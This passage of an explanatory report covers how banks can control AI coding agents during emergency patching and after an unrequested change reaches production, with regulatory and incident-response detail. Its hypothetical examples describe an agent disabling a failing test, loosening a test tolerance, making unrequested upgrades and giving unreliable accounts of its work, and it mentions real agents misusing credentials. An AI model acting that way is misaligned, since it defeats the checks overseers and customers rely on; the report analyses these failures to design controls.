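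The gap matters more for agents that make decisions than for agents that write code. An agent that decides loan applications affects customers directly, and checking each decision by hand would remove most of the benefit of using it, so the critics have a strong case there. The bank can test a coding agent's code before it affects anyone. If the agent damages the default model, comparing the model's outputs before and after the change can reveal the damage, whether or not anyone has validated the agent. Validating the agent would also offer limited assurance, because it may make a different edit the next time it gets the same task.

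Including agents in the guidance would not have created an enforceable duty either, since the guidance creates none for the models it covers. Critics could reply that guidance often has more influence than its legal status suggests. Banks treated the 2011 guidance as the standard for 15 years, and the same American Banker piece reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, concluded that the guidance was a rule under the Congressional Review Act.

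For coding agents, the more serious omission is the 2011 passage on model code. It would have applied directly to the income script, whether a person or an agent edited it and whether or not the agent itself counts as a model. The OCC (2026) has since given its examiners a framework for generative and agentic AI, but a bank can restore the missing control without waiting for a supervisor. The bank's policy can require the model owner's approval for any edit that changes a model's estimates, and independent validation if the change is material.

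## Emergency fixes and the surge in security patches

Under ordinary change control, a change waits until someone has tested and approved it. If a payment system has stopped working, or criminals are breaking in through a flaw in its code, waiting can do more harm than an imperfect fix. Banks therefore keep a shorter route for emergency changes and leave some of the testing and approval until afterwards. In 2026 AI tools found so many security flaws that banks had to fix far more of them, and faster. Several large US banks had outages that November, which executives and officials linked to the rush to fix these flaws.

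### What the emergency route allows

The European Union requires banks to manage emergency changes with "adequate safeguards", including temporary workarounds and patches (updates that correct faults in existing software). Banks must document, re-evaluate, assess and approve these changes after implementation. The approver must still be independent of the people who requested or implemented the change, because that rule covers all changes.

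The regulation does not specify who may declare an emergency or how soon the later approval is due. Banks must set deadlines for installing patches and have a procedure for escalating missed deadlines, but they don't have to set a deadline for reviewing an emergency change.

In the US, FFIEC's *Emergency Modifications*, part of the 2004 examiners' handbook, was more explicit about what a bank could shorten. It called for shorter request, evaluation and approval procedures, followed as soon as possible by detailed evaluation and documentation. Banks were expected to test the change first whenever possible. If they couldn't test it thoroughly, they needed backups and an established way to reverse it. Examiners have used a newer booklet since 2024, so the old text is a guide to long-standing practice, not a current standard.

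Each bank has to fill in the details itself. A reasonable division would be:

| Step | Before the fix goes live | Can wait |
|---|---|---|
| Request | A short ticket naming the fault, the system and the permitted files | Full description and risk assessment |
| Testing | A check that the fix works and the system still starts | The full test suite and a replay of past transactions |
| Approval | Agreement from one named person who neither wrote nor prompted the fix | Formal approval by the system's owner |
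| Fall-back | A backup and a rehearsed way to undo the change | Nothing |
| Records | Automatic logging of every command and edit | The written account |

The manager on duty for the affected service could declare the emergency, unless that manager is also making the fix. A coding agent should not be able to declare one, because it could then choose the route with the fewest checks. The EU rules also apply least privilege to emergency access and require banks to withdraw access promptly once nobody needs it, so a bank that gives an agent access to a live server should remove that access as soon as the fix is in.

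### Why extra edits get through

Suppose someone discovers that the date library in the late-fee example has a flaw that lets attackers take over the bank's server, and the library's maintainers release a corrected version. On Friday evening a developer tells a coding agent to "get rid of this vulnerability tonight". The task is now the library upgrade that nobody requested in the original example.

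The agent upgrades the library. One test of interest calculations then fails because the new version counts days differently, so the agent switches the test off. It also upgrades four other libraries that have minor security warnings.

The emergency route weakens most of the controls that would normally catch these edits. The request is vague, so the reviewer has no clear scope to check the diff against. The bank has postponed the full test suite, so nobody notices that one test no longer runs. The reviewer has a few minutes and mainly wants to know whether the flaw is gone. By the later review, the extra upgrades are live and seem to work, and removing them would take another change.

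The effect grows if emergencies become common. Consider the hypothetical bank described earlier, with 5,000 changes a month, of which 1% contain a consequential extra edit, and reviewers who catch 80% of those edits. Suppose they catch only 30% in emergencies. If 5% of changes are emergencies, about 11 extra edits reach production each month, roughly two of them from emergency changes. If 20% are emergencies, the total is 15, with seven from emergency changes. The 30% is a guess, because none of the benchmarks described earlier tested agents or reviewers under this kind of time pressure.

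### AI finds flaws faster than banks can fix them

*When machines attack* (Crisanto, Currat and Yong, 2026), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute at the Bank for International Settlements, says the time attackers take to exploit a flaw after it is discovered has shrunk from weeks to minutes. The paper cites Anthropic's report that its restricted model Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software. Anthropic also reported that more than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched.

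Organisations were already falling behind on security patches. Crisanto and colleagues cite Verizon data showing that organisations fully fixed only 26% of the critical flaws on a US government list in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier. Unpatched software had also overtaken stolen passwords as the most common way for attackers to get in.

The number of patches then rose sharply. The security firm Qualys counted more than 1,200 flaws that Microsoft addressed in November, nearly 20 times as many as in November 2025, according to Reuters' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). Stanciuc's *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (2026) reports a Wall Street Journal count of about 1,400 fixes in Microsoft's October update, up from about 170 a year before. The growth rates differ, but either increase would strain a process built for the old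 volume.

Supervisors responded by asking banks to patch faster. Buch (2026), who chairs the supervisory board of the European Central Bank (ECB), wrote to the chief executives of the large banks the ECB supervises. In the letter, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, Buch asked them to "accelerate vulnerability and patch management at scale" and to submit action plans by 31 October. The letter set no deadline for installing patches. Buch suggested change management that allows rapid fixes "while maintaining operational stability", and asked managers to assess whether they had enough staff, tools and capacity for changes. To free up specialists, the ECB postponed its annual IT risk questionnaire from September to February.

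Buch also stressed that DORA remains valid, so EU banks can't treat the letter as permission to skip the later approval of an emergency change. The EU's three financial supervisory authorities (ESAs) likewise worked within existing law in their *ESA statement on frontier AI models* (2026). Crisanto and colleagues found that authorities in about a dozen jurisdictions were also mostly reinforcing existing rules, although they increasingly considered scheduled patching too slow. A UK group of financial firms and authorities expected the time available for fixes to fall from weeks to days, and sometimes hours. Pape reported in *ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI shrinks the clock* (2026) that US regulators had set no formal expectations by late May.

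In *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, an International Monetary Fund note, Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) put more weight on containment and recovery. They agree that fixes must keep pace with machine-speed attacks, but they also want banks to divide their networks so that an intruder who gets into one system can't reach the rest. Containment helps change control because a flaw on a server that can't reach anything valuable is less urgent, which gives the bank time to test the patch properly.

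Before the outages, some officials saw the danger of hurrying. Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks* reports that Andrew Bailey, who chairs the Financial Stability Board, wrote to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors about it in August. According to FStech's *Andrew Bailey warns frontier AI could accelerate cyber threats*, he warned that faster fixes could create operational risks if testing, change management and recovery can't keep up.

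### The November 2026 outages

On Monday 16 November, JPMorgan Chase had a disruption that also affected other banks, Reuters reports. Bank of America and Wells Fargo had outages the same week, according to Forlini (2026) in *'A failure of implementation'*. Microsoft, Apple, the US aviation regulator and the National Security Agency (NSA) also had failures within days. None of the companies or agencies called its failure an attack, and most blamed system upgrades that went wrong, Stanciuc reports, citing the Wall Street Journal.

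Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, gave the most direct public explanation from a bank on 24 November, when he attributed the glitches to real-time AI cybersecurity patching and assured customers that their money was safe (Betz (2026), in *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*). A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner had already told Forlini that botched patches were linked to the outages at banks and the NSA. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that company patches were sometimes causing short-term disruption.

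Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told a House committee that there was no indication so far that the outages were related. This doesn't necessarily contradict the others, because several banks could each install a different faulty patch in the same week if they were all hurrying, without any technical link between the failures.

The Washington Sun, citing three unnamed people, reported that Wall Street executives and the NSA had privately told members of Congress that rushed fixes for AI-found flaws were to blame. Stanciuc notes that her own outlet had not verified the Sun's account. Two unnamed people told Reuters that banking regulators had contacted lenders to make sure the incidents were contained and not linked to a cyberattack.

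The attribution to rushed patches is credible because the head of one of the affected banks made it publicly, but it does not show that coding agents made unrequested changes. In these accounts, AI's main role was to find the flaws. It is unclear who or what wrote the patches that failed, how much testing the banks postponed, and whether any patch contained an unrequested edit. Forlini reports that Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors to patch flaws exposed by Mythos, on top of 3,000 of its own staff. People were evidently doing much of the work, though some may have used agents.

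### Whether to wait or patch at once

A bank can test a new patch fully before installing it and risk an attack in the meantime, or install it immediately and risk an outage. The right choice depends on the flaw the patch fixes, as an example with mostly invented figures illustrates.

Suppose a breach would cost the bank $100 million and an outage $5 million. Full testing takes a week and lowers the chance that the patch causes an outage from 4% to 1%. Skipping the tests therefore adds 3% × $5 million, or $150,000, to the expected cost of outages.

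The risk of waiting depends on how likely attackers are to use the flaw. Josh Bressers of the security firm VulnCheck told Reuters that about 100,000 flaws had become public in 2026 and that attackers were known to have exploited 1,363 of them, or about 1.4%. We can pessimistically assume that all of this exploitation would happen during the week of testing, and that one exploited flaw in 50 leads to a breach at this bank.

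| | Typical flaw | Flaw that attackers are already using |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a breach during the week | 0.027% | 2% |
| Expected cost of waiting | $27,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Added outage cost of skipping the tests | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| Cheaper choice | Test first | Install now |

If the bank treated every patch as an emergency and installed 200 a month without full testing, it would have about six more outages a month than if it tested them all. Attackers would exploit only about three of the 200 flaws those patches fix.

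The bank often can't tell in advance which three. According to a US state banking regulator's *Patching Fact Sheet*, attackers used about 28% of the known exploitable flaws disclosed in 2024 within a day of their disclosure. If the bank waits for reports of attacks, it will sometimes act too late, so it also has to consider whether the system faces the internet and what an intruder could reach from it.

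If AI made exploitation about five and a half times as likely, installing at once would become the cheaper choice for typical flaws too. But the $150,000 covers only outages. A patch that also switches off a test or alters a calculation might cause no outage and still cost the bank money months later.

### Making quick fixes safer

The bank can improve both options, first by limiting itself to **one fix per change**. If it combines ten fixes that each have a 4% chance of causing an outage, the bundle has a 34% chance of causing one, and reversing it would reopen all ten flaws. With separate changes, the bank can reverse only the fix that failed, and extra edits are easier to see. In the Friday-night example, the four other library upgrades would each need their own ticket. This approach requires more deployments, and a bank can't always split a vendor's bundle.

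**Staged release** means installing a change for a small share of servers or customers first, watching the results, and then extending it to the rest. Suppose the first stage covers 2% of customers, and an outage there costs 2% of the full $5 million. If every faulty patch fails visibly at that stage, the added outage cost of skipping the tests falls from $150,000 to $3,000, which makes installing at once cheaper than waiting, even for a typical flaw. If some faults don't show up early, installing at once is still cheaper on these figures as long as the first stage reveals more than about 84% of them.

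The first stage needs to be large to catch a rare fault. If a patch breaks one payment in 1,000, a stage with 500 payments has a 61% chance of showing no failures, while a stage with 5,000 has less than a 1% chance. The rounding edit from the late-fee example would not make payments fail at any stage, so the bank would still need to replay past transactions to find it.

Staging also leaves two versions running at once, as happened by accident at Knight Capital, so a bank needs to know which version each server runs and that the two versions can work together. Servers in later stages remain open to attack, so the stages should last hours rather than weeks.

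With **automatic rollback**, software restores the previous version if errors pass a set limit, without waiting for a person to decide. The agent that wrote the patch should not be able to edit that limit, for the same reason it should not edit the reconciliation test. Rollback restores the code but doesn't correct wrong charges the new version already made. Rollback also brings back the security flaw the patch fixed, so the bank needs a stopgap, such as disabling the affected feature or cutting the server off from the rest of the network.

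**Planned downtime** gives staff time to install a patch and test it on the real system before customers return. The Institute of International Finance, an industry body cited by Crisanto and colleagues, argues that supervisors should see planned downtime as responsible security practice, not as an operational failure. In *Frontier AI*, the European banking lobby AFME similarly asks supervisors to let firms adjust their limits on service downtime so that they can patch.

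The request is reasonable if a short closure on Sunday night prevents a longer one on Monday morning. However, the industry has an interest in looser limits, and customers who need to make a payment lose access either way. Supervisors could allow more downtime if banks announce it in advance and report how much they use. Even then, banks may not be able to wait until Sunday to fix a flaw that attackers are already using.

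Finally, the later review needs a deadline, since the EU regulation doesn't set one. Two working days is a sensible starting point. An independent reviewer would run the postponed tests and the usual scope check, then approve or reject each edit. In the Friday-night example, running the old test suite on Monday would reveal the disabled interest test. If the deadline passes, a senior manager should have to extend it in their own name. Reversing the fix automatically would be too risky because it could reopen the flaw.

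At 20 minutes each, these reviews would take about 330 hours a month for a bank with 1,000 monthly emergency changes, which is full-time work for two people. A bank that can't spare two people is probably using the emergency route too often.

### A failure of implementation or a passing cost

People in the industry disagree about what the November outages mean. Amit Shah, founder of the AI company InstaLILY, told Forlini that they were "a failure of implementation". He said AI finds a flaw in seconds but may not identify what else the fix will break, and the person approving the patch sees a recommendation but not the systems it affects. Jeff Collins, who runs the IT company WanAware, similarly blamed testing and deployment safeguards that still work at human speed.

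Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance sees the outages as a temporary effect of necessary repairs. He agrees that staff can't always test every update fully, but he expects discoveries and patches to peak and then fall as companies fix the underlying problems. He compares the work to closing a bridge to repair a crack, which is disruptive but much better than a collapse.

If the problem is implementation, banks with staged releases and quick rollback should have fewer outages per patch than banks without them, even at the peak of the surge. If the problem is mainly volume, outages should fall everywhere as the backlog shrinks. Nobody has published figures that would allow this comparison. The backlog may take a long time to shrink, because many of Mythos's discoveries were still unpatched and new code will bring new flaws.

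Steinhauer is probably right that banks could not have avoided all disruption, because leaving thousands of known flaws open would have been worse. But his comparison also supports Shah's criticism, because a highway department chooses when to close a bridge and warns drivers first, while the banks' customers found out when they couldn't reach their accounts.

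## When an unrequested change is found in production

A wrong rounding rule can run for months before anyone notices it, whereas staff notice an outage within minutes. Suppose the late-fee change goes live, and 30 days later a developer on another team notices that some interest postings are a cent lower than they should be under the bank's documented rule. The faulty code is still running, and the agent that wrote it may be working on something else.

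The bank should then:

1. Stop the agent and suspend its credentials.
2. Preserve the logs.
3. Establish what else the agent touched.
4. Roll the change back or repair it.
5. Correct customers' accounts.
6. Look for the same edit elsewhere.

This order works when the error does harm slowly. If the code is doing serious damage every minute, someone should immediately cut the system off from customers or markets while a colleague deals with the agent.

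### Containing the agent

The bank should first suspend the agent's account, because the agent may still be editing the same files, and any repair it attempts would mix new edits with the ones under investigation. The bank should not delete the account, since the logs refer to it. It should also replace any password or token the agent could have read, because an agent can use credentials nobody meant it to have, as the one at PocketOS did. If dozens of teams share one agent account, suspending it stops all their work, so someone may be tempted to delay. Using separate credentials for each task avoids this problem.

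Some of the logs expire, so they need to be saved quickly. With Claude Code's default 30-day limit, the record of the failed reconciliation test could disappear on the day the developer notices the error. An investigator should copy the session log, the pull request, the deployment records and the database log to storage that neither the agent nor the developer can change. The agent's own account can't replace these records because it may be wrong, as the Replit agent's was.

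If nobody ran the scope check before the merge, the investigators should run it now. The check would also find the looser test and the new date library. They should also list every program that calls the money function and search the agent's other sessions for commands on live systems.

### What the rounding edit costs

Suppose the bank posts interest to 2 million savings accounts every day. It calculates each amount to a tenth of a cent, and the last digits are evenly spread, so the switch to half-even makes one posting in 20 a cent lower:

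2,000,000 × 1/20 × $0.01 = $1,000 a day

Over 30 days this comes to $30,000. No posting is off by more than a cent, and the average customer loses 1.5 cents in the month, so the bank can't expect complaints to reveal the error.

The reconciliation test had been loosened, so it did not catch the error before deployment. It found a 60-cent gap, which was within the new tolerance of $1.00. With one posting in 20 a cent lower, a gap of that size corresponds to a sample of about 1,200 postings.

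The bank's daily bookkeeping would not reveal the error either. The bank enters the same rounded amount in the customer's account and in its own ledger, so the two agree. Someone has to recalculate the interest independently, which doesn't take much work. Recalculating 60 random postings under the documented rule would give a 95% chance of finding at least one error.

### Knight Capital and the hasty rollback

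A rollback is often the fastest way to stop the harm, but it can also make it worse, as the broker Knight Capital found in a 2012 failure that did not involve AI.

*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (SEC, 2013) describes how Knight prepared its order router for a new programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, a feature Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never removed. The new code also reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched Power Peg on.

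Power Peg originally counted the shares it had traded and stopped when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the code and did not retest Power Peg. From then on, the old feature would send orders indefinitely if anything activated it.

Knight's technician installed the new code on seven of eight servers but missed the eighth, which still had Power Peg on it. On the morning of 1 August, orders carrying the flag reached that server and activated the old feature. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold short. It lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute of trading.

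Knight's staff searched for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This restored the old software, which had been safe only as long as no order carried the flag. Incoming orders still carried it and activated Power Peg on those servers too.

The SEC found that Knight had no procedures to guide staff through a serious incident, and that its technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Knight had also missed a warning before the market opened at 9:30 that morning. Starting at about 8:01, an internal system sent staff 97 automated emails mentioning a Power Peg error, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff generally didn't read them.

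Before a rollback, someone should check what has changed since the old version last ran, including data, settings and other programs. At the bank in the late-fee case, reversing the whole pull request would bring back late fees on bank holidays. After 30 days, other code may also depend on the new date library.

A narrow repair is better here. A developer restores the old rounding rule and test tolerance but leaves the holiday fix in place. At $1,000 a day, the bank can take two days to test the repair, whereas Knight was losing money too fast to wait even two minutes. The restored test should fail by about 60 cents on the code now in production and pass on the repaired code.

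### Correcting accounts and searching for similar edits

To correct the accounts, the bank needs the unrounded interest amounts. If it stored only the rounded amounts, it has to recalculate the unrounded ones from balances and interest rates. About 1.57 million of the 2 million customers will have lost at least a cent. Mailing each of those customers a letter at 50 cents would cost $785,000, while the credits total $30,000, so it makes more sense to explain the credit in a line on the next statement.

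Customers are owed whatever their account terms promise. If the terms don't mention rounding, the bank could argue with some justification that half-even rounding comes closer to the exact total, so customers lost only a small windfall. But $30,000 is hardly worth disputing. If the postings had been interest on loans, customers would have paid $30,000 too little, and the bank would probably let them keep the difference.

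The correction is also a mass change to live accounts, so it needs its own ticket, a trial run and independent approval to avoid becoming a second unauthorised change.

The last step is to search for similar edits. The bank can check its code for other switches to half-even rounding, and for pull requests that changed code and also raised the tolerance of the tests that check it. It should also look for the cause. If an outdated instruction file led the agent to change the rounding rule, every agent that reads the file may make the same edit.

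Knight had an earlier chance to do this kind of search. In October 2011, one of its trading desks mistakenly used leftover test data to generate live quotes, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. It restricted the hours of the system involved, changed one of its controls and added an item to a checklist, but did not consider whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders. The SEC criticised Knight for limiting its responses to changes meant "to prevent the exact problem at hand from recurring".

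### How auditors grade the failed control

If the bank is listed in the US, its auditor also has to grade the controls that failed. The auditor follows the PCAOB's *An Audit of Internal Control Over Financial Reporting*, the standard also known as AS 2201, which has three grades:

| Grade | Meaning | Whom the auditor tells in writing |
|---|---|---|
| Deficiency | A control does not let staff prevent or detect errors in the accounts in good time | Management; the auditor also informs the audit committee that it has done so |
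| Significant deficiency | Less severe than a material weakness, but important enough to merit the attention of those who oversee financial reporting | The audit committee |
| Material weakness | There is a reasonable possibility that the controls will not prevent or detect a material error in good time | Management and the audit committee, before issuing the audit report |

A company with even one material weakness can't describe its internal control over financial reporting as effective, and its auditor must say so publicly.

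A control can be deficient in its design or in its operation. The design is deficient if the bank never required the owner of the reconciliation test to approve changes to it. The operation is deficient if the bank did require this and the reviewer skipped the file.

The PCAOB grades a control gap by the errors it could let through, so an actual error of only $30,000 does little to determine the grade. The size of that error was largely luck, and investors want to know whether the controls would have stopped an edit that moved far more money.

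Estimating the potential error is harder than adding up the actual one. Suppose the 2 million postings total $3 million a day, or about $1.1 billion a year, and the auditor considers an error of $50 million material. Even the loosened test limits some errors. If it allows a total error of $1.00 across 1,200 postings, an error spread evenly across all postings could reach about $1,670 a day, or roughly $600,000 a year, before the test failed. That is well below $50 million, so by this estimate the bank has an ordinary deficiency.

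But an agent that can raise the tolerance to $1.00 can also raise it to $1,000. If nobody controls edits to the tests, the auditor can't rely on the test to limit errors and has to look for another control that would catch a large one. Suppose the finance department compares each month's interest with average balances and rates, and investigates any gap above 1%. An error of up to about $11 million a year could go unnoticed, but that is well below $50 million. The auditor might then conclude that there is a significant deficiency, especially if agents can edit tests throughout the bank's accounting systems. Without the monthly comparison, a 5% error would be $55 million, and a material weakness becomes much more likely.

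The missed rounding edit and the unapproved tolerance affect the same account, so together they may also deserve a higher grade than either would alone.

The auditor's opinion on internal control applies to the last day of the financial year. If the year ends on 31 December and the bank closes the gap in June, the old weakness need not lead to an adverse opinion, as long as the new control works for long enough before year-end. A gap discovered in January still counts if it existed on 31 December.

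### When to tell regulators

Regulators require banks to report incidents based on their effects, so a bank does not have to report a change just because nobody requested it.

| Where | What the bank must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| US | An incident that has materially disrupted the bank's operations or services, or is reasonably likely to | As soon as possible, and within 36 hours of determining that such an incident has occurred |
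| EU | A "major" technology incident | Within 4 hours of classifying it as major, and 24 hours of becoming aware of it; a fuller report within 72 hours of the first, and a final one a month later |
| UK, until 17 March 2027 | Anything the regulators would reasonably expect to know | Immediately for matters with a serious regulatory impact; payment providers have 4 hours to report major incidents |
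| UK, from 18 March 2027 | An operational incident that poses a risk to consumers, the firm or the financial system, above set thresholds | As soon as practicable, normally within 24 hours of determining that it meets a threshold; for payment providers, within 4 hours of detecting it |

In the United States, the OCC's *12 CFR Part 53*, which applies to national banks, defines a computer-security incident as an event that causes actual harm to a system or its information. The Federal Reserve and the FDIC have matching rules for the banks they supervise. The cause can be an honest mistake. The OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC's *Computer-Security Incident Notification Requirements for Banking Organizations and Their Bank Service Providers* (2021) lists, among the incidents a bank should report, a failed system change that causes widespread outages.

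The rounding edit arguably harmed the integrity of the bank's records, but it didn't materially disrupt anything, so the bank would not have to report it. The agencies had proposed to count violations of internal policies as incidents, but they dropped this from the final rule. They encourage banks that are unsure to contact their regulator, and generally don't expect to penalise a bank that reports something by mistake.

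**European Union.** *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/301* (2025) sets the deadlines. A separate regulation, 2024/1772, defines which incidents are major. Apart from certain malicious intrusions, an incident is major only if it affects critical services and crosses at least two thresholds, such as more than 100,000 affected clients or costs above €100,000.

The rounding edit could cross both thresholds. It took at least a cent from each of 1.57 million customers, and investigating and correcting it could easily cost more than €100,000. The bank could reasonably argue that the edit isn't an incident under DORA, because the definition includes compromised system security and a wrong rounding rule doesn't compromise it. But a bank with more than a million affected customers should check that argument with its supervisor before the deadline. Smaller incidents that recur can also add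 up to one major incident, so a bank whose agents keep making similar edits should assess them together.

**United Kingdom.** The new rules start on 18 March 2027, according to the FCA's *Operational incident and third party reporting* (2026). The FCA's *Operational Incident Reporting* (2026) gives an example similar to the late-fee case. An analyst uploads a wrong payment file, the end-of-day reconciliation fails to flag mismatched transactions, and the firm sends out incorrect settlement instructions. The FCA treats these linked events as one incident. The late-fee bank should likewise assess the rounding edit and the loosened test together.

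Even so, the bank probably would not have to report them under the new rules. The FCA's threshold for harm to consumers is "intolerable" harm from which they can't easily recover, and 1.5 cents a month is far below that. The PRA's *Operational resilience* (2026) sets a separate threshold, which is met if an incident could threaten the bank's safety and soundness or, for the largest banks, the stability of the financial system. If an incident meets either threshold, the bank must normally send a final report within 30 working days of resolving it.

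None of these incident rules covers an edit that disrupts no service and damages no data, such as the date library upgrade, or one that a reviewer catches before deployment. The bank should still record both kinds, because they may reveal a weak control that the auditor needs to know about. In the UK, the general duty to keep regulators informed will remain after March 2027. A supervisor would not be interested in one unrequested library upgrade, but would probably want to know if agents had bypassed approval hundreds of times.

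### Who answers for the change

Regulators hold the firm responsible first. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the first case under the market access rule, without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013). The order named only the company, although it also criticised the chief executive's annual certification. He had mistakenly certified that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, when the rule required him to certify that its controls did comply.

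In the UK, named managers can also be personally liable. In April 2018 TSB, a bank with about 5.2 million customers, moved its accounts to a new platform over a weekend. SABIS, a technology company owned by TSB's Spanish parent, had built the platform and was to run it. The data moved successfully, but online, mobile and telephone banking failed, and all 550 branches had problems. Restoring normal service took more than six months for some customers, and TSB paid £32.7 million in redress, according to Financial Planning Today's *PRA fines TSB’s ex-information head for IT failings*. The PRA and the FCA jointly fined the bank £48.65 million, and the PRA also fined its former information head.

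The PRA then fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer, £81,620. Its *Final Notice* (2023) found that he had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that TSB supervised SABIS properly. About two weeks before the move, SABIS had sent a letter saying it was confident that the platform was ready. Some tests were unfinished, and its own suppliers' assurances included caveats. Abarca relied on the letter without checking whether SABIS had examined those assurances critically. He also failed to ensure that TSB formally reassessed SABIS after smaller, earlier launches had run into trouble.

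The case did not involve a coding agent, but managers who use one can make a similar mistake. An agent's summary that "all tests pass" is also an assurance from whoever did the work. A manager who approves code for release based only on such summaries, or who ignores a series of earlier unrequested edits, would struggle to show that they took reasonable steps.

The comparison is limited because Abarca was responsible for a project that affected the whole bank, and a regulator is unlikely to fine a manager over one rounding rule. The standard also requires only reasonable steps, so a manager who had restricted the agents' access, required independent review and acted on warnings would have a good defence even if an edit still got through. The PRA acknowledged that Abarca had played an important part in postponing the original migration date, but it fined him because he did not do enough to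 check that the supplier was ready for the new one.

From March 2027, the PRA will also expect each bank's chief operations manager to take overall responsibility for incident reporting, though that manager won't have to approve every report. In the EU, DORA gives a firm's management body ultimate responsibility for its technology risk.

Buying a coding agent does not transfer a bank's duties to the vendor, just as hiring SABIS did not relieve TSB of its duties. The bank may be able to recover some of its losses from the vendor, but this depends mainly on the contract, and software contracts often cap the vendor's liability.

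The bank's claim against the vendor would be strongest if the product failed to do something the vendor promised, such as enforcing a setting that blocked access to the money function. It would be much weaker if the agent had permission to edit the file and the bank's reviewer approved the change. The vendor could reply that it supplied a tool that proposes code, and that the bank decided to deploy it.

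US rules directly require companies that perform services covered by the Bank Service Company Act to tell their bank customers as soon as possible about an incident likely to disrupt those services materially for four hours or more. A company that only supplies a coding tool may not be covered, and even if it is, a rounding error would not count as such a disruption. The bank should therefore use the contract to require what the law may not, including prompt notice of known faults, preservation of logs after an incident, and help with the investigation.

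## What examiners ask and which controls firms have adopted

Bank examiners request documents, interview the people responsible for coding agents, test some controls, and judge whether those controls match the bank's risks. They rarely watch an agent at work. For most of 2026, US examiners had little written guidance on agents, which the federal agencies had left out of their April model risk guidance. State supervisors published a set of questions in September. On 4 November, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) gave its examiners their own framework in Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026).

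### The OCC's framework

The OCC uses "super intelligence" to mean everything that US law previously called artificial intelligence, together with the "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities" of those technologies. Its definition includes ordinary coding agents and can include much simpler programs, although the term usually means AI far more capable than any human. The OCC took the term from an executive order published in the Federal Register on 2 October. It also disclosed that it used AI to help prepare the framework, and that a human reviewed, edited and approved the text.

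The framework has 16 components, which the OCC groups under six pillars. The right-hand column below applies each pillar to the late-fee bank.

| Pillar | What the examiner considers | A question for the late-fee bank |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Which actions the agent may take | May it edit the shared money function, or only the fee function? |
| Risk | What follows if its output or action is unfit for purpose | Which other systems call the money function? |
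| Control | What prevents unauthorised, inappropriate or unsafe actions | Does software block edits to the reconciliation tests, or does the bank rely on a written instruction? |
| Oversight | Who monitors the agent and who is accountable for its use | Who answers for the agent's pull requests? |
| Resilience | Whether the bank can detect, contain and repair a failure while its critical services continue | How would anyone discover a wrong rounding rule? |
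| Assurance | What evidence shows that the controls still work | Can the bank trace the live code back to a ticket and a session log? |

The OCC's examples of AI use include lending decisions, payments, fraud detection and customer service, but not software development. The list is not exhaustive, however, and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that the framework's cybersecurity component extends to secure development. Examiners can apply the framework to coding agents, though they will have to adapt questions that the OCC wrote mainly for other uses.

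The framework creates no expectations or enforceable standards for banks, and the OCC does not expect them to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk, and they should tailor their work to the bank's size and how much is at stake in each use.

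A bank without a register of its agents has therefore not breached the framework. But an examiner who asks for a register and learns that the bank has none will probably go on to ask how it controls access and changes, and the bank's duties in those areas are binding. Morrison Foerster points out that the document still helps banks understand what examiners may consider.

### Rating the risk of a coding agent

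The OCC offers an illustrative method for sorting AI uses into risk tiers. It suggests giving more weight to a use's potential consequences, the transfer of agency (how far the bank lets the system act on its own) and the degree of human oversight than to technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts.

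A coding agent fits awkwardly between those two. Its pull request is a draft, which suggests a low rating, but a draft of a fee function becomes the fee function once somebody merges it. The bank should therefore rate the agent by the systems its code will reach and by the checks that its code must pass on the way. The same model could get very different ratings, as in these invented arrangements:

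| What the agent does | Possible consequence | Agency and oversight | Reasonable rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests edits to an internal web page | Staff see a broken page | A developer applies each edit | Low |
| Opens pull requests for the fee system | Customers pay wrong charges | A second developer approves each one | Medium |
| Opens pull requests for the fee system | Customers pay wrong charges | Another agent approves them | High |
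| Repairs live servers overnight | Payments stop or data disappears | Nobody approves the commands beforehand | Highest |

The medium rating assumes that the second developer reads the diff. If reviewers approve the diff without reading it, the second arrangement is much closer to the third than the bank's rating suggests. The examiner therefore has a reason to test the review as well as confirm that it takes place.

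Morrison Foerster lists further factors that a bank may consider, including reversibility, data sensitivity, permission scope and interdependencies. The late-fee agent's two kinds of action differ in reversibility. A developer can restore the old rounding rule in minutes, but refunds that have reached customers' accounts are hard to take back.

### The parts that matter most for coding agents

**Permitted actions.** The OCC suggests that a bank may document what an agent is designed to do and not to do, who may start it, which data and systems it may use, what actions it could take, and when a person must review or suspend it. These are standing limits. Each task still needs its own authorised scope, because an agent that is generally allowed to edit the money function may have no reason to edit it for a particular task. An examiner who sees only the standing limits would miss the rounding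 edit, so it makes sense to ask for the scopes of some individual tasks as well.

**Material change.** The OCC suggests that banks revisit this documentation and the risk rating after a material change. Here, that means a change in the agent or in how the bank uses it. Change control usually covers the software that the agent edits, so a bank could record every change to its fee system without recording when its coding agent switched to a new model.

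In the earlier experiments, the framework, the model and even a single sentence in the settings affected how often agents went beyond the request. A new framework or model, or an edit to the agent's standing instructions, could therefore count as a material change.

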